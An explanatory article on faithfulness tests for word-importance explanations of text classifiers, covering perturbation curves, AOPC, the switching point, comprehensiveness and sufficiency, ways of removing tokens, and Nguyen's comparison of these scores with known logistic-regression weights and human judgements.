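# Perturbation Curves, the Switching Point and the Area Over the Perturbation Curve as Tests of Text Explanations

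## Word-importance explanations and what faithfulness means

A perturbation curve shows how a text classifier's output changes as someone removes words from the input, starting with those an explanation ranks as most important. Researchers in natural language processing use these curves to test explanations, and they usually reduce each curve to one of two numbers, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) or the switching point. If an explanation has identified the words that produced a decision, removing them should change the decision. Researchers disagree about how much the numbers reveal, and part of the disagreement is about what such an explanation should provide.

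A text classifier is a model that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. For film reviews, the classes may be just "positive" and "negative", and the model predicts the one with the higher probability. It processes the text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. A neural network uses so many numerical parameters to compute the probabilities from the tokens that nobody can tell from the parameters why it classified a particular review as positive.

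An attribution method tries to answer that question for one text at a time. It gives every token a score, called an attribution, for how much the token contributed to the predicted class. Many methods give negative scores to tokens that count against the prediction. Sorting the tokens by score produces a ranking, and users typically see the top-ranked tokens as highlighted words.

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) describes a negative film review that a neural network classified as positive. The reviewer calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and says he can be hilarious, but warns that this film contains nothing of the kind. The explanation highlights "funniest" and "hilarious" as evidence for the positive label and ranks "disappointment" high among the words against it. A developer can guess from these words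 why the prediction was wrong. The network seems to have counted praise for the actor's other work as praise for the film.

### How attribution methods score words

Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion or word omission, scores a token by removing it, running the model again and measuring the change in output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used this kind of erasure to find the words that mattered to sentiment models. Because the method removes only one word at a time, it can understate the importance of words that duplicate one another. For example, if "funniest" and "hilarious" would each be enough for a positive prediction, removing either one changes little.

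Gradient saliency measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), an early application to text, took the idea from work on images. The gradient measures only sensitivity, so some researchers multiply it by the embedding to estimate how much the token contributed to the output.

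*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method that deals with outputs that have levelled off. When a model already gives one class a probability near 1, small changes to the input barely change the output, so the plain gradient can be close to zero even for a decisive word. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a neutral baseline, such as all-zero embeddings, moves in small steps towards the real input and averages the gradients along the way.

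LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed and records the model's output on each. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work with any classifier, so it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

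SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A token's score is the average change in the model's output when that token is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the tokens could be added. Computing this average exactly is impractical for all but the shortest texts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore offers an approximation called Kernel SHAP, which fits a weighted linear model to outputs on inputs with parts missing, much as LIME does.

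Many neural networks compute an attention weight for each position in the text, which sets how much that position's internal representation contributes to the next step. Researchers have often presented these weights as explanations. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, object that a representation may already contain information from other tokens when the model weights it, so a high weight at one position does not necessarily mean that the word there mattered.

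The methods run the model on different inputs. Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP use texts with words missing. Integrated gradients uses blends of the input and the baseline, which generally don't correspond to any text. Gradient saliency and attention weights require only the original input. A deletion test also runs the model on texts with words missing, so leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP resemble the test that people use to judge them.

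Explanation methods often contradict one another, so a user with two conflicting rankings of the words in a review needs such a test to find out which describes the model better. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that every method makes assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent or which altered inputs count as neighbours of the original.

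### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

One explanation can be better than another in faithfulness or in plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to keep the two apart. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did with the input, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. In their example, a judge receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it, and believes that the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

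Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights do not reflect how the model reached its output.

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If we instead asked people which words *they* would use to classify the text and presented their answer as the explanation, it would be entirely plausible but contain no information about the model.

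Attention weights are a less contrived case. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) described a negative film review for which a network's attention weights made "waste" look like the reason for the verdict, as a reader would expect. When they substituted very different weights that made "was" look like the main reason, the output stayed at 0.01, still firmly negative. On the IMDB film reviews, the ranking of words by attention also agreed only weakly with other rankings. The average Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

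The low correlations are weaker evidence than the substituted weights, because gradients and leave-one-out are attribution methods too, and Jain and Wallace concede that neither suffices to interpret a neural network. The substitution is a bigger problem for the claim that the model called the review negative *because* it attended to "waste". But other researchers replied, as Bastings and Filippova report, that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every setting.

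The converse mistake is to reject an explanation because it looks silly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a message came from a Christianity newsgroup or an atheism newsgroup. It reached 94% accuracy on messages outside the training set, yet LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The training data suggest that the classifier really did rely on such words, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those came from the atheism group. Nguyen found something similar in a film-review classifier that treated "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a positive review.

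Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, show that a model's reasons for an answer can differ greatly from a person's. They trained a model that encodes text with the language model BERT-base on RACE, a reading-comprehension dataset in which each item has a passage, a question and four candidate answers. The model chose the right answer 65.7% of the time. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its original answer on 64.0% of the samples (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had answered wrongly), and for most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Random guessing would have matched the original answer about a quarter of the time.

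A person marking the important words in a RACE item would surely mark some in the question. For many of these predictions, though, an attribution that gives the question almost no weight could be accurate. The experiment therefore undermines the practice of grading attributions by their match with human annotations. It does not establish whether such an attribution is accurate for any single item, because a model might use the question when it is present and still reach the same answer from the passage and options without it. Lyu and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks wrong, either the model reasons differently from a person or the explanation is unfaithful, and we cannot tell which from how the explanation looks.

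### Testing without an answer key

An explanation cannot be compared directly with the model's actual reasoning, because nobody has a readable record of that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot grade the explanation either, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to grade against. The correct class labels do not help, since an explanation also has to account for wrong predictions, such as the one about the Steve Martin review.

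Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they looked for a way to evaluate integrated gradients. They considered a method from image recognition, which alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score drops. A large drop might mean that the attribution method had found the important pixels, or that the altered image was unlike anything in the network's training data. They could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the data.

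Some researchers judge attribution methods by axioms, general properties that any such method should have. For example, if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the predictions differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Axioms can reveal a bad method, but Lyu and colleagues note that axioms are at most necessary conditions, so a method could satisfy all of them and still be unfaithful.

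In special cases, researchers can find out which words a model relies on. They can inspect the weights of a very simple classifier, or plant words in the training data that the model must rely on. Neither method works for an ordinary neural network trained on ordinary data.

Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. Lyu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to define it case by case, through whichever test they use. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the general idea leaves several choices open, and that different tests settle them differently. They prove that a test which removes the highlighted words and a test which keeps only those words can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Jacovi and Goldberg would judge faithfulness by degree instead of yes or no. An explanation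 simplifies the model, so it is certain to mismatch the model on some inputs, and users need to know whether it is faithful enough for their task and kind of text.

Deletion tests don't need a correct explanation to compare against, because they check only the weaker claim that the highlighted words mattered more to the decision than the rest did. A tester can check this using just the model's inputs and outputs. Deleting the words that supposedly mattered most should change the output, while deleting those that supposedly mattered least should leave it roughly the same. With the Steve Martin review, the tester would delete "funniest", then "hilarious", and track the probability of "positive". If it fell no further than it does after deleting two random words, the developer would have learned little about this prediction from the highlighting.

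Ju and colleagues took the same step when they blanked out the questions in RACE. This step relies on assumptions that may not hold. Jacovi and Goldberg point to the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently, which fails if "hilarious" counts for more once "funniest" has been removed. Bastings and Filippova point to the assumption that a review with missing words still resembles the training data, which it may not. The probability of "positive" may fall because the word is gone or because the remaining text is strange, and the tester cannot tell which from the size of the fall.

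## How the perturbation curve and its scores are computed

To draw a perturbation curve for one text, a tester first runs the classifier on the whole text and notes the predicted class and its probability. The tester sorts the tokens by their attributions for that class, from highest to lowest, then runs the model without the top token, without the top two, without the top three, and so on. After each run, the tester records the probability of the original class, even if the model now predicts another one. The tester keeps the original ranking throughout and does not compute new attributions after each removal.

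Let p(0) be the probability of the predicted class on the whole text, and p(k) its probability once the top k tokens are gone. Plotting p(k) against k gives the perturbation curve. The drop after k removals is

d(k) = p(0) − p(k)

If the ranking begins with the tokens that mattered most, the curve falls steeply at first. AOPC measures this by averaging the drops over K removal steps:

AOPC = [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(K)] / (K + 1)

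The divisor is K + 1 because the average includes step 0, where the whole text is present and the drop is zero. On a plot, each drop is the gap between a horizontal line at p(0) and the curve below it, which is why the score is an area *over* the curve.

The switching point depends only on which class the model predicts:

switching point = s / L

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, and s is the smallest number of removals after which the model predicts a different class. A better ranking has a higher AOPC and a lower switching point. The tester averages each score over all the texts in a test set. To compare attribution methods, the tester keeps the same model, texts and way of removing tokens, so that only the order of removal differs.

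### From image regions to words

The curve comes from research on images. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted an objective way to judge heatmaps, which colour each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's decision. They warned against judging a heatmap by whether it covers the right object. For example, a heatmap that covers every stroke of a handwritten 3 doesn't show which parts distinguish the 3 from an 8 or a 9.

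They extended an earlier test that flipped single pixels in black-and-white images. Their version divides a colour image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrites them with random values, starting with the square the heatmap ranks highest, an order they named "most relevant first". They introduced AOPC to summarise the result. They chose random values because they counted a region as highly relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowered the network's score, and they did not want the result to depend on a specialised way of removing information. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated this ten times on each of 5,040 images per dataset. They overwrote only the first 100 squares, 15.7% of the image, and noted that the order of the irrelevant regions is usually unimportant in such comparisons.

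Three of the same researchers then helped apply the test to text. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, trained a neural network that sorted newsgroup messages into twenty topics with 80% accuracy. They "deleted" a word by setting its embedding to zero. Unlike Samek and colleagues, they computed the attributions for the *true* topic of each message and plotted the network's accuracy over many messages instead of its score for one class.

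Because they scored words by relevance to the true topic, they could run two experiments. In one, they deleted the most relevant words first from correctly classified messages, so accuracy should fall quickly if the ranking is good. In the other, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance first from misclassified messages, so accuracy should rise if those words had misled the network.

The second experiment tests whether a method can recognise evidence *against* a class. Arras and colleagues compared layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and gives each word a positive or negative share, with a method that squares the gradients and so never gives a negative score. Deleting the words with the smallest squared gradients changed accuracy less than deleting random words did. A squared gradient near zero marks a word with little influence,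 but the test was to find words that were evidence against the class. The result therefore doesn't show that the gradient method was bad at finding influential words.

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) repeated this pair of experiments on three convolutional networks. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) adapted them to single sentences by removing at most three words from each, and summarized the change in accuracy as one number per method.

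All these text experiments require the correct labels, which people who use a classifier seldom have. Nguyen therefore returned to using the predicted class and introduced the switching point, along with a version of AOPC that stops after ten words (K = 10). With two classes, using the predicted class instead of the true one can make little difference. In the Steve Martin review, which the model misclassified as positive, "funniest" is the strongest evidence both for the predicted class and against the true one, so either version would delete it early. With twenty topics, the two versions can differ because a word that counts against the correct topic may not support the predicted one.

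Removing words until the class changes is an older method than the name "switching point" suggests. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, credit the term to Nguyen but note that Martens and Provost had already used essentially the same procedure to explain how linear models classify documents. Martens and Provost were looking for counterfactual explanations, which are sets of words without which the model would have made a different decision. Ramon and colleagues therefore report the switching point as the number of features removed rather than the share, so it equals the size of the counterfactual explanation.

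Serrano and Smith used the switching point to test attention weights, calling it the "fraction of items removed before the first decision flip", but their items are the word or sentence representations that reach the attention layer. They write that, ideally, one would compare each ranking with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision. Finding that set means trying every subset, and a 100-item text has about 10^30 subsets, so they compared several rankings with one another instead. A low switching point therefore shows that removing items in one ranking's order changed the class sooner than using the other rankings did, though a still smaller set might exist.

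### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations select a set of tokens without ranking them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, needed scores for such selections, which they call rationales. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the snippets that support each answer. Agreement with those snippets measures plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues added two scores for faithfulness. For a set of tokens R, they are

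comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without R)

sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(R alone)

Both scores use the probability of the class that the model predicted for the whole text. High comprehensiveness means that the model became much less confident without the selected tokens. For sufficiency, lower is better, and a score near zero means that the model was about as confident with the selected tokens alone as with the whole text.

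The same selection can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If "funniest" and "hilarious" duplicate each other, an explanation that selects only "hilarious" has good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because "funniest" remains when the tester removes "hilarious".

Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that removing the tokens selected as evidence for a prediction made the model more confident in it. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with only those tokens than with the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues found an average sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The classifier was weak, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) of 0.471.

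Applying these formulas to a ranking requires a cut-off for how many top tokens go into R. DeYoung and colleagues first set the cut-off for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point out in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference* that many datasets have no human rationales, and that scores with different cut-offs are not comparable across datasets.

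A fixed number of tokens would not solve the second problem. The average text in ERASER's datasets ranges from 16 tokens to 4,761, so removing ten tokens would destroy most of one text and 0.2% of another. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also define a version with five cut-offs, at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. If d(1%) is the drop after removing the top 1%, then

AOPC comprehensiveness = [d(1%) + d(5%) + d(10%) + d(20%) + d(50%)] / 6

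The divisor is again the number of steps plus one. AOPC sufficiency has the same form, but the tester keeps the top 1%, 5% and so on and removes everything else. Four of the five cut-offs lie in the first fifth of the ranking, so the score mostly reflects the order of the highest-ranked tokens, and the order within the bottom half has no effect. The bins also save computation, since a 4,761-token article takes 4,762 runs of the model for a full curve but only six for the binned score.

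On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured an AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings. Because of the divisor, LIME's score corresponds to an average drop in the model's confidence of about 0.22 across the five cut-offs. Deleting up to half of a review at random already lowers confidence somewhat, so the random score serves as a baseline for the others.

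### A worked example

In an invented example, a two-class classifier reads a text of five tokens, *a* to *e*, and gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90. Three attribution methods rank the tokens differently, and the table shows the probability of that class as the tester removes tokens in each order.

| Order of removal | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | 5 removed | AOPC | Switching point |
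|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.355 | 0.4 |
| d, a, b, c, e | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.283 | 0.6 |
| b, c, a, d, e | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.360 | 0.6 |

For the order a, b, c, d, e, the drops from 0.90 are 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.40. They add up to 2.13, and dividing by K + 1 = 6 gives an AOPC of 0.355. With two classes, the prediction changes when the probability falls below 0.5. This happens after two of the five removals, so the switching point is 2/5 = 0.4.

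The order that starts with *d* does badly on both scores because removing *d* first barely changes the output and delays every useful removal by one step.

The scores rank the other two orders differently. AOPC is slightly higher for b, c, a, d, e, while the switching point is better for a, b, c, d, e. From the third removal onwards, both orders have deleted the same tokens, so their outputs differ only in the first two steps. The order starting with *b* has a larger drop after one removal (0.39 against 0.30) and a smaller drop after two (0.39 against 0.45). Its drops therefore add up to 0.03 more, and dividing this by six gives the difference of 0.005 in AOPC.

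The switching point does not measure the sizes of these drops. The order starting with *b* lowers the probability to 0.51, just above the boundary, at the first step and leaves it there at the second. If those two values had been 0.49, its switching point would have been 0.2 instead of 0.6, the best of the three, but its AOPC would have risen only from 0.360 to 0.367. The orders starting with *b* and *d* both have a switching point of 0.6, although the one starting with *b* removes most of the model's confidence two steps earlier.

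The table also shows that the effect of removing a token depends on which tokens have already been removed. Removing *d* from the full text lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88, but removing it after *a*, *b* and *c* raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.42. Removing *b* lowers the probability by 0.39 if it is removed first, but by only 0.15 if it is removed after *a*. The curve therefore can't be divided into separate measurements of each token's importance.

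### Versions of the same scores

Researchers use the names AOPC and comprehensiveness for slightly different calculations, so scores from two papers may not be comparable even if they use the same model and texts. The smallest difference is the divisor. ferret, a Python library for evaluating explanations, divides the sum of the drops by K, which gives 0.426, 0.340 and 0.432 for the three orders in the table. If every text has the same number of steps, the choice of divisor scales all the scores equally and can't change which method comes first. But it does change the highest possible score. With five steps and a divisor of six, a ranking that brought the probability from 1 to 0 with its first token would score only 0.83.

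Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, remove tokens one at a time until none are left, then divide the sum of the drops by L + 1. They call this average comprehensiveness and note that it is the same as AOPC. "Comprehensiveness" can therefore mean a single drop at one cut-off, an average over five bins or an average over the entire curve.

Percentage bins are a problem for short texts because several bins can remove the same tokens. In a five-token text, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% all come to one token or less. If the tester rounds up, the first four bins each remove only the top token and the last removes three. For the order a, b, c, d, e, a plain average over all five bins is 0.34. The ferret code skips a bin that would remove the same tokens as the one before it, which leaves two bins and an average of 0.40.

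A tester can also remove the least relevant tokens first, in which case a good ranking keeps the curve high for as long as possible. If the attributions have signs, this removal starts with the tokens that count against the prediction, which should make the model more confident. Nguyen also used AOPC this way, deleting the words that an explanation ranked as evidence for the other class. The drops should then be negative, and a lower AOPC is better. In the Steve Martin review, this test would begin with words such as "disappointment".

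Over the whole ranking, sufficiency is the area over the curve produced by removing the least relevant tokens first. Zhou and Shah compute sufficiency by starting with an empty text and adding tokens from the top of the ranking. For the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, the model receives *a*, then *a* and *b*, and so on. Removing *e*, then *d*, then *c*, and so on from the full text gives the model the same texts in reverse. The partial texts behind the table include neither *a* alone nor *a* and *b* alone, so the sufficiency of that order can't be computed from its perturbation curve.

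Zhou and Shah combine the two scores by subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, which gives the area between the two curves. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on models that process scanned documents. Its 17 measures also include an area between perturbation curves, along with AOPC and sufficiency.

Other researchers report the area *under* the curve. If they average p(k) over the same steps, including step 0, this area is p(0) minus AOPC. For the order a, b, c, d, e it is 0.90 − 0.355 = 0.545. A lower value is better, but the ranking of attribution methods for a given model stays the same. Zhou and Shah, however, plot the drops instead of the probabilities, so their comprehensiveness is the area under a rising curve and a higher value is better.

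Researchers also use the random baseline in different ways. DeYoung and colleagues list the scores of random rankings, averaged over ten runs, next to the other scores. Samek and colleagues plot AOPC relative to a random order, and Saifullah and colleagues subtract the AOPC of a random order to get a single score. For the switching point, Ramon and colleagues use a baseline that is harder to beat than a random order because it uses some information from the model. It picks features at random but, if the first pick doesn't lower the model's score, discards it and tries another.

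For the switching point, the tester must also decide how to handle a text whose predicted class never changes. This happens easily if the model assigns an empty text to the same class as the full one. Serrano and Smith exclude such texts. Zhou and Shah give them a value of 1, the worst possible. Ramon and colleagues stop after 30 features and separately report how often the class changed within that limit. Without this rate, a method that changed the class only for easy texts could have a misleadingly good average.

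### What each score requires and leaves out

The switching point requires only the predicted label after each removal, so a tester can compute it for a commercial classifier that returns only a label. AOPC, comprehensiveness and sufficiency also require the probability of that label, or another numerical measure of the model's certainty. None of these scores requires the correct label, unlike the accuracy curves of Arras and colleagues.

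The switching point requires little, but it ignores the size of every drop. It doesn't distinguish a fall from 0.90 to 0.49 from a fall to 0.01, and it is unaffected by anything after the class changes. It also becomes poor at separating rankings if nearly all the tokens must be removed before the class changes. Serrano and Smith found this with some of their models, for which the median share of removed items was at or close to 1. They add that the opposite problem would arise in tasks such as translation or language modelling, where a model has so many possible outputs that almost any removal might change the result.

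AOPC averages the sizes of the drops, so a small early drop and a large late one can produce the same score as two medium ones. The score also depends on the model's initial confidence, which limits comparisons between models.

Both scores use only the order of the attributions, not their sizes. Zhou and Shah call such scores value-agnostic. Suppose one explanation gives five tokens attributions of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and another gives them 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. A user would take the first to mean that one token largely determined the prediction and the second to mean that all five contributed about equally. Both explanations put the tokens in the same order, so their AOPC and switching point are identical. Five tokens have 120 possible orders, so AOPC can take at most 120 values for this text. A good score supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that the shades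 of highlighting are in the right proportion.

How to order the words by their attributions is a separate choice. Nguyen sorted by signed value, so words supporting the prediction came first. Sorting by absolute value would move a strong opposing word such as "disappointment" towards the top, and deleting it would probably make the model more confident in "positive". The same attributions could then receive a worse AOPC.

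### Ways of removing a token

Every formula above refers to a text without certain tokens, but a tester can produce such a text in several ways. Take the words "Martin can be hilarious" from the review, and suppose that "hilarious" is the token to remove. The main perturbation operators are:

- Deletion. The model receives a shorter text, "Martin can be", and whatever followed "hilarious" moves up to take its place. Zhou and Shah use this operator and describe it as a popular practice.
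- Replacement with a mask token. The text keeps its length, and the model receives a special symbol where "hilarious" stood. Models such as BERT learn from large amounts of text in which this symbol hides words that they have to predict. The ferret library offers a choice between masking and deletion.
- Replacement with a padding or unknown-word token. A padding token normally fills short texts up to a common length, and an unknown-word token stands for words outside the model's vocabulary. Here the tester puts one of them in the middle of an ordinary sentence.
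- A zero embedding. The position remains, but every number in the embedding of "hilarious" becomes zero. Arras and colleagues removed words in this way. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* tried it as an alternative and got similar results.
- Hiding the token from attention. Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero and scale up the other weights so that they again add up to 1. Without that correction, the representation of the text would shrink towards zero in a way that the model never met in training.
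- Substitution of a likely word. A language model fills the gap, and the classifier receives a complete sentence such as "Martin can be funny" or "Martin can be difficult".

These operators remove different information. Hiding a word from the final attention layer may leave traces of it in the representations of neighbouring words. Deleting "hilarious" from the input prevents this but changes the positions of the words after it. Replacing it with a likely substitute keeps the sentence fluent, but the new word may itself be evidence for or against the prediction.

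The unit of removal also matters, because removing only one token of a multi-token word leaves a fragment. Saifullah and colleagues avoid this by summing the attributions of a word's tokens, adjusting for their number, and removing the whole word at once. In classifiers that represent a text by word counts, such as those of Ramon and colleagues, removing a word means setting its entry to zero, which deletes every occurrence.

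Researchers often choose an operator by convention, but Saifullah and colleagues choose theirs with a preliminary test. They replace between 10% and 80% of the input at random, using each candidate in turn, and keep the operator that lowers the model's performance least. They reason that all the candidates remove the information, so any extra drop in performance is more likely to come from the input being unfamiliar to the model. In LayoutLMv3, which reads a document's words, layout and image together, replacing text with the mask token lowered performance less than using padding or zero embeddings.

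## How deletion scores compare with known weights and human guesses

A ranking of words can get a high AOPC because it is accurate or because the model's prediction for that text was easy to overturn. To find out how far AOPC and the switching point measure accuracy, Nguyen compared them with the word weights of a classifier simple enough to read, and with how well people could guess a neural network's output from the highlighted words.

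### A classifier with readable weights

Nguyen used film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and messages from the Christianity and atheism groups of the Twenty Newsgroups collection. Nguyen trained a logistic regression and a feedforward neural network with 512 hidden units on each dataset. The logistic regression classified 80% of the test reviews and 92% of the test messages correctly, and the network did slightly better on both. The rankings came from leave-one-out, LIME with 500 to 5,000 altered copies of each text, gradient saliency (for the network only) and a random order.

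Logistic regression adds up evidence word by word. If c₁ is the contribution of the first word, meaning its weight multiplied by its value in the text, then

log-odds of the predicted class = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here b is a constant, and the probability of the class rises and falls with the log-odds. Deleting a word subtracts its contribution, whichever other words are present. For any number k, the k deletions that lower the probability most are therefore the k words with the largest contributions. Sorting the words by contribution gives the highest AOPC and the lowest switching point that any order could reach, and leave-one-out produces exactly this order. (The argument assumes that deleting one word leaves the values of the others alone. Some implementations rescale each text to a standard length, which makes it approximate.)

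The table shows the results for logistic regression.

| Ranking | AOPC, films | Switching point, films | AOPC, newsgroups | Switching point, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0073 | 0.6586 | 0.0116 | 0.8617 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.3168 | 0.1747 | 0.1855 | 0.4394 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | 0.3509 | 0.0811 | 0.2013 | 0.3098 |
| LIME, 2,000 samples | 0.3628 | 0.0547 | 0.2092 | 0.2336 |
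| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.3693 | 0.0474 | 0.2128 | 0.1895 |
| Known weights (leave-one-out) | 0.3724 | 0.0449 | 0.2342 | 0.1595 |

LIME estimates the weights from samples, so more samples should bring its ranking closer to the true one. Both scores improve with each increase in the number of samples, on both datasets, and approach the optimum without passing it. This is good evidence that the scores can detect random error in a ranking when the model adds up word weights.

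The switching point was much more sensitive to this error. On film reviews, LIME with 500 samples already reached 85% of the best possible AOPC, but its switching point was almost four times the optimum. This is probably because Nguyen's AOPC stops after ten words are deleted, and even a rough estimate identifies most of the strongest words. In texts that keep their class after ten deletions, the switching point also depends on the order of the weaker words.

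AOPC was less informative about evidence *against* the prediction. When Nguyen deleted the opposing words from film reviews, AOPC was −0.0786 for LIME with 500 samples and −0.0795 for the known weights. Many such differences were not statistically significant. Nguyen expected small values because a text should contain less evidence against the predicted class than for it.

None of this necessarily holds for a neural network, where the effect of one deletion can depend on the others. Suppose again that "funniest" and "hilarious" duplicate each other, and that a third word has a moderate effect by itself. The best single deletion is the third word, but the best pair to delete is "funniest" and "hilarious", so no deletion order is best after both one and two deletions.

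The check also included no systematically wrong ranking, such as one that puts the words a person would choose at the top. LIME's rankings were noisy versions of the correct ranking, and the random order was unrelated to it.

The neural network had no known weights to compare with. On film reviews, leave-one-out and saliency had the highest AOPC, at 0.2440 and 0.2439, and LIME with 5,000 samples scored 0.2425. Leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of deleting each one alone, which is also the first step of the test, so its good score is weak evidence of faithfulness. On newsgroup messages, the switching point and AOPC ranked the two leading methods differently. Saliency had to delete 22% of the words to change the class and leave-one-out 27%, but leave-one-out had a slightly higher AOPC (0.1422 against 0.1418). The AOPC covered only the first ten words deleted, while changing the class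 took about a quarter of the message.

### Scores follow the classifier's confidence

The scores in the table above seem to depend on more than the explanation. Even with the best possible ranking, changing the predicted class required deleting 4.5% of the words in a film review and 16% in a newsgroup message. Nguyen suggests that a few words such as "terrific" can decide the sentiment of a review, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more words.

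Within a single dataset, too, explanations tended to score worse on both the switching point and AOPC when the neural network was more confident. Nguyen compared the film reviews' ranking by confidence with their ranking by each score, using the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For the switching point, the correlation was 0.93 for LIME with 500 samples, 0.83 for LIME with 5,000 samples, and 0.81 for both leave-one-out and saliency. For AOPC, the correlations were between −0.87 and −0.90.

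The shape of the probability curve accounts for much of this. If a review's log-odds start at 1, deleting words that contribute 3 to the log-odds lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12 and changes the class. If they start at 5, deleting words with the same contribution lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.88. The evidence identified by the explanation is equally strong in both reviews, but the probability drops more than five times as much in the first.

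Even random deletion gave a correlation of 0.58 between the network's confidence and the switching point, because changing a confident prediction takes more deletions, whichever words are deleted. The correlation was somewhat lower for the better explanation methods, but at 0.81 confidence still predicts most of the variation in the reviews' ranking.

A low AOPC for one review is therefore poor evidence that its explanation is bad. An average over many reviews is safer when the tester compares methods on the same texts and model, because every method is tested on the same mix of confident and uncertain predictions. Some texts still affect the average more than others. AOPC scores can differ most between methods on uncertain predictions, where the drops are large, while confident predictions can dominate the average switching point.

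Comparisons between models are riskier. The best AOPC on film reviews was 0.37 for logistic regression and 0.24 for the neural network. These averages don't show whether the network scored lower because its explanations were worse, because its predictions were more confident, or because it spread its evidence over more words.

### Guessing the network's output

For the human comparison, Nguyen showed crowdworkers a whole text with its top ten or twenty words highlighted and asked which class the network had predicted, whether or not the network was right. Researchers call this task forward simulation. The texts were 162 film reviews and 144 newsgroup messages, chosen to include both right and wrong predictions. Five workers judged each explanation, which gave 8,100 judgements on films and 7,200 on newsgroups. Workers had to pass a quiz first, and one item in five was a test question with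 an obvious answer.

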